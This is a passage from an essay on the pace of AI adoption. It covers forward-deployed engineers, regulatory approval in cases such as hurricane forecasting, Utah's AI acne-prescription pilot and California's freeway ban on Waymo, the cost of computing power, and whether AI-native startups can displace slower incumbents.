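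An AI can learn a lot from a call centre's records, which contain thousands of conversations about the same few problems. It would be harder for an AI to learn how a firm negotiates with its suppliers if nobody has written that down. Encouragement from employers may also matter as much as training, since the survey Nielsen describes found that untrained workers used AI much more when their employers encouraged it.

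### The engineers AI companies send to customers

AI companies are hiring large numbers of people to install their products, which suggests that AI cannot yet do its own adoption work. These hires include forward-deployed engineers, software engineers who work inside a customer's organisation and build the seller's product into its systems (Rijo, 2026, *Forward-deployed engineer*). Job postings for the role rose by more than 800% in nine months of 2025, according to the job site Indeed. American postings passed 7,300 in the first nine months of 2026 (Nazarova, 2026, *Forward deployed engineers*).

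Job postings aren't hires, and Nazarova's company sells this kind of engineering, but the largest technology companies are also spending heavily on it. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced it would invest $1 billion in an organisation to place thousands of engineers with customers, according to TechRadar's *Who really needs Forward Deployed Engineers around AI?*. OpenAI set up a Deployment Company and agreed to buy Tomoro, a consulting firm. Microsoft announced a similar organisation two days after AWS, according to Convective's *The Forward-Deployed Engineer Gap*. By October, *Thousands of specialized engineers deployed by AWS, Anthropic* (Hale, 2026) listed Anthropic among the companies sending out engineers.

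The companies that have the best AI models and know how to use them are hiring forward-deployed engineers. Drawing on an article by the consulting firm McKinsey, Neely (2026), in *Forward-deployed engineers expose the services core of AI (McKinsey)*, concludes that this hiring is good evidence that AI can't yet fit itself into a large organisation. Someone has to fit it to a specific process, with its own data and exceptions, and Neely regards this as skilled labour that has to happen on site.

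But the number of engineers doesn't show what share of the work AI does. An engineer with coding agents may now finish in a month what used to take a team half a year. Installation then gets cheaper, more customers want it, and AI companies hire more engineers even though each project needs fewer. Engineer-months per project would be a much better measure, but the companies announce the total number of engineers instead.

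Suppose AI companies had 5,000 such engineers in teams of five, and each team finished two projects a year. They would complete 2,000 projects a year. The United States has roughly 20,000 firms with 500 or more employees, so giving each of them one project would take ten years. If better agents let each team finish eight projects a year, it would take two and a half years. In either case, the millions of smaller firms would have to use standard products.

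Neely also mentions the strongest counterargument, that engineers are needed only until they solve the early integration problems and standard products take over. Palantir, the data analysis company that pioneered the role, gives this some support. Until 2016 it had more forward-deployed engineers than ordinary software engineers, according to *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?* (Orosz, 2025). Palantir was founded in 2003, so its product took more than a decade to get past that stage. Coding agents should make the change quicker for AI companies, but we don't know by how much.

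### Approval and liability

AI can prepare an application for approval, but it can't approve it or be held responsible when something goes wrong. How long approval takes depends a lot on how quickly people can see whether the AI works.

Hurricane forecasting is a favourable case for AI adoption. The US National Hurricane Center, a government agency whose mistakes can be fatal, has adopted AI quickly. It has used AI models since June 2025 and now ranks Google DeepMind's among its best tools, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). On average, that model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day ones.

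Adopting it also took little work. Forecasters already compared the output of several computer models before issuing a forecast, so they could add one more without changing their jobs. With every storm, they learn within days which model was right. People still make the centre's official forecast, so no one had to decide whether an AI could be responsible for an evacuation. The case is therefore weak evidence about how much adoption work AI can do, but it suggests that the waits can be short in a cautious institution.

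Keeping people in charge may make hurricane forecasts less accurate. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry found that DeepMind's model predicted storm paths better than the official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days. His figures covered only part of one season, through September 6. If the advantage lasts, official forecasters could improve their forecasts by relying on the model more.

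Collecting such a record in medicine usually requires permission first, but Utah has tried to grant permission while the record is still being collected. On October 5, 2026, a state-approved pilot began in which an AI from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

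These stages depend on the number of patients, not on elapsed time. Nolla Health would reach the 500th patient in less than a month at 20 new patients a day, but it would take well over a year at one a day. A company can therefore shorten its wait by finding patients faster, which it couldn't do under a fixed two-year review.

But 500 patients are enough only for mild treatments. If none of them were seriously harmed, the upper limit on the true rate of serious harm would be about 3/500, or 0.6%, by a standard statistical rule of thumb. That might be fine for an acne cream but is far too high for a heart drug that millions of people take. Showing that serious harm affects fewer than one patient in 10,000 would take about 30,000 patients without a single case. Utah's method could still work for such drugs, but with much longer stages. Other states would also have to agree, and each may want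 its own pilot.

Utah already lets another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. Renewing a prescription is an easier decision, because a doctor has already chosen the drug.

Regulators can also withdraw permission they have already given. On November 11, 2026, California barred the driverless cars of Waymo, Google's sister company, from freeways. Several cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports these events and Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human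 drivers.

Waymo was banned despite a good average accident record, and the ban may have been reasonable. Police can deal with a human driver who ignores a roadblock by stopping that driver, but all of Waymo's cars run similar software, so the others may make the same mistake. The accident record also comes mostly from normal traffic, so it is weak evidence of how the cars behave around police and roadworks.

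Better AI might have shortened this wait by writing and testing a correction quickly, but Waymo would still need to convince the state that the correction works. By November 30 the company had issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). The ban did not affect most of the business, and Waymo's cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

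So an optimist can reasonably expect regulators to cut some waits, which would justify moving part of the three years for approval out of the table's waiting column. But people in Utah's government designed the faster process there, and an AI that works ten times as fast doesn't produce such a process by itself.

### Equipment and computing power

Chatbots need little new equipment, and an agent that can use software through the screen may even let a firm keep its old software for longer. Driverless taxis, hospital scanners and factory robots have to be built and paid for. AI can help design better machines, but owners may still keep old ones that work, as factory owners once did with steam engines.

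AI does need computing power, and the best models can be expensive. O'Shei (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that Claude Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on benchmarks run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. If an employee costs $50 an hour, using the model at that price saves money only on tasks that would take the employee more than about 32 minutes, before counting the time the employee spends checking the result. Benchmark tasks are harder than most office work, so a typical request would cost much less.

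O'Shei recommends using such a model for long jobs that can run overnight and sending everything else to cheaper ones. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, similarly think many tasks already don't justify the price of Fable 5.2. The price hardly matters for everyday uses, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, finds the model not appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5 at most of them. It could matter for adoption work, which involves many long, complicated tasks that need the best models.

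Prices may not stay an obstacle for long. Fable 5.2 is considerably cheaper than Fable 5.1, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a piece of text about the length of a short word). Customers can also get answers 2.5 times as fast by paying double. A firm could use the faster service to shorten a migration project, as long as the rest of the work could be done quickly enough.

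The supply of hardware is harder to increase quickly. The market research firm IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take up about half of available memory chip production capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). IDC expects PC shipments to fall by about 14% in 2026, so AI is making some ordinary office equipment scarcer just as firms might want to replace it.

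If millions of firms set agents to work on their own reorganisation at the same time, computing power would run short, because those agents would compete for chips with everyone who already uses AI. AI companies order computing power well ahead, so they couldn't meet a sudden jump in demand within months. Prices would rise, and the firms with the least to gain would wait. This would probably delay adoption by a few years at most, since companies are building data centres very fast.

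### Whether new firms can bypass slow ones

Amodei and Patel both suggest that new firms built around AI could get around the waits by replacing slow incumbents. A new insurer, for example, would have no old software to connect, no staff to retrain and no jobs to redesign. Skipping those steps removes 11 of the 20 years in the table.

New internet companies had a similar advantage over shops. Amazon opened its website in 1995, but 30 years later online sales were only about 16% of American retail sales, according to the US Census Bureau. Established chains such as Walmart made many of those sales. But Uber started in New York in 2011 and by 2017 was making more daily trips there than the city's yellow taxis. Uber's drivers brought their own cars and its customers already had phones, so it could grow without buying much. A retailer had to build warehouses, and people still had reasons to go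 to shops.

Uber also succeeded partly by starting first and arguing with regulators later. Two AI-based entrants, Waymo and Nolla Health, haven't been able to do that. Waymo depends on permission that California can withdraw, and Nolla Health started with a physician approving every prescription. In law, entrants face ownership rules as well as licensing. Most American states don't let nonlawyers own a law firm, although Arizona dropped that rule in 2021. An AI company could therefore sell software to lawyers anywhere in the country, but could buy or start a law firm in very few places.

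Entrants that sell to large organisations also have to get through procurement. The lawyers and security staff who must approve Claude Code at a big company would also want to examine a startup's product, and might be more suspicious of a firm they had never heard of. To sell cloud software to American federal agencies, a company generally needs a security authorisation called FedRAMP, which has often taken a year or more. In 2025 the programme began testing a version with automated checks that should take weeks. If that works, software will have shortened one of these waits, though only after officials agreed to rely on it.

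A new firm staffed mostly by AI would also struggle, for now, to satisfy its customers. If it took on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index and used Claude Fable 5 without human help, clients would reject most of the work. It could hire people to fix the mistakes, but then it would need managers, training and offices, and would become more like its competitors.

AI companies' choices suggest that they see more money in helping incumbents than in replacing them, at least for now. AWS spent its $1 billion on engineers for existing customers, when it could have funded new insurers and accounting firms. Those customers already have licences, data and people who trust them. But AWS also depends on selling to such companies and would be reluctant to compete with them, so an investor without such customers might choose differently.

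New firms are most likely to displace existing ones quickly where customers can switch with a few clicks, need nobody's permission and can see at once whether the work is good, as with translation, simple design or small software projects. Those industries could change within a few years even if their oldest firms never adapt. Rules protect hospitals, courts and defence suppliers much more, so anyone who expects new firms to transform them quickly needs to explain how the rules would change first.
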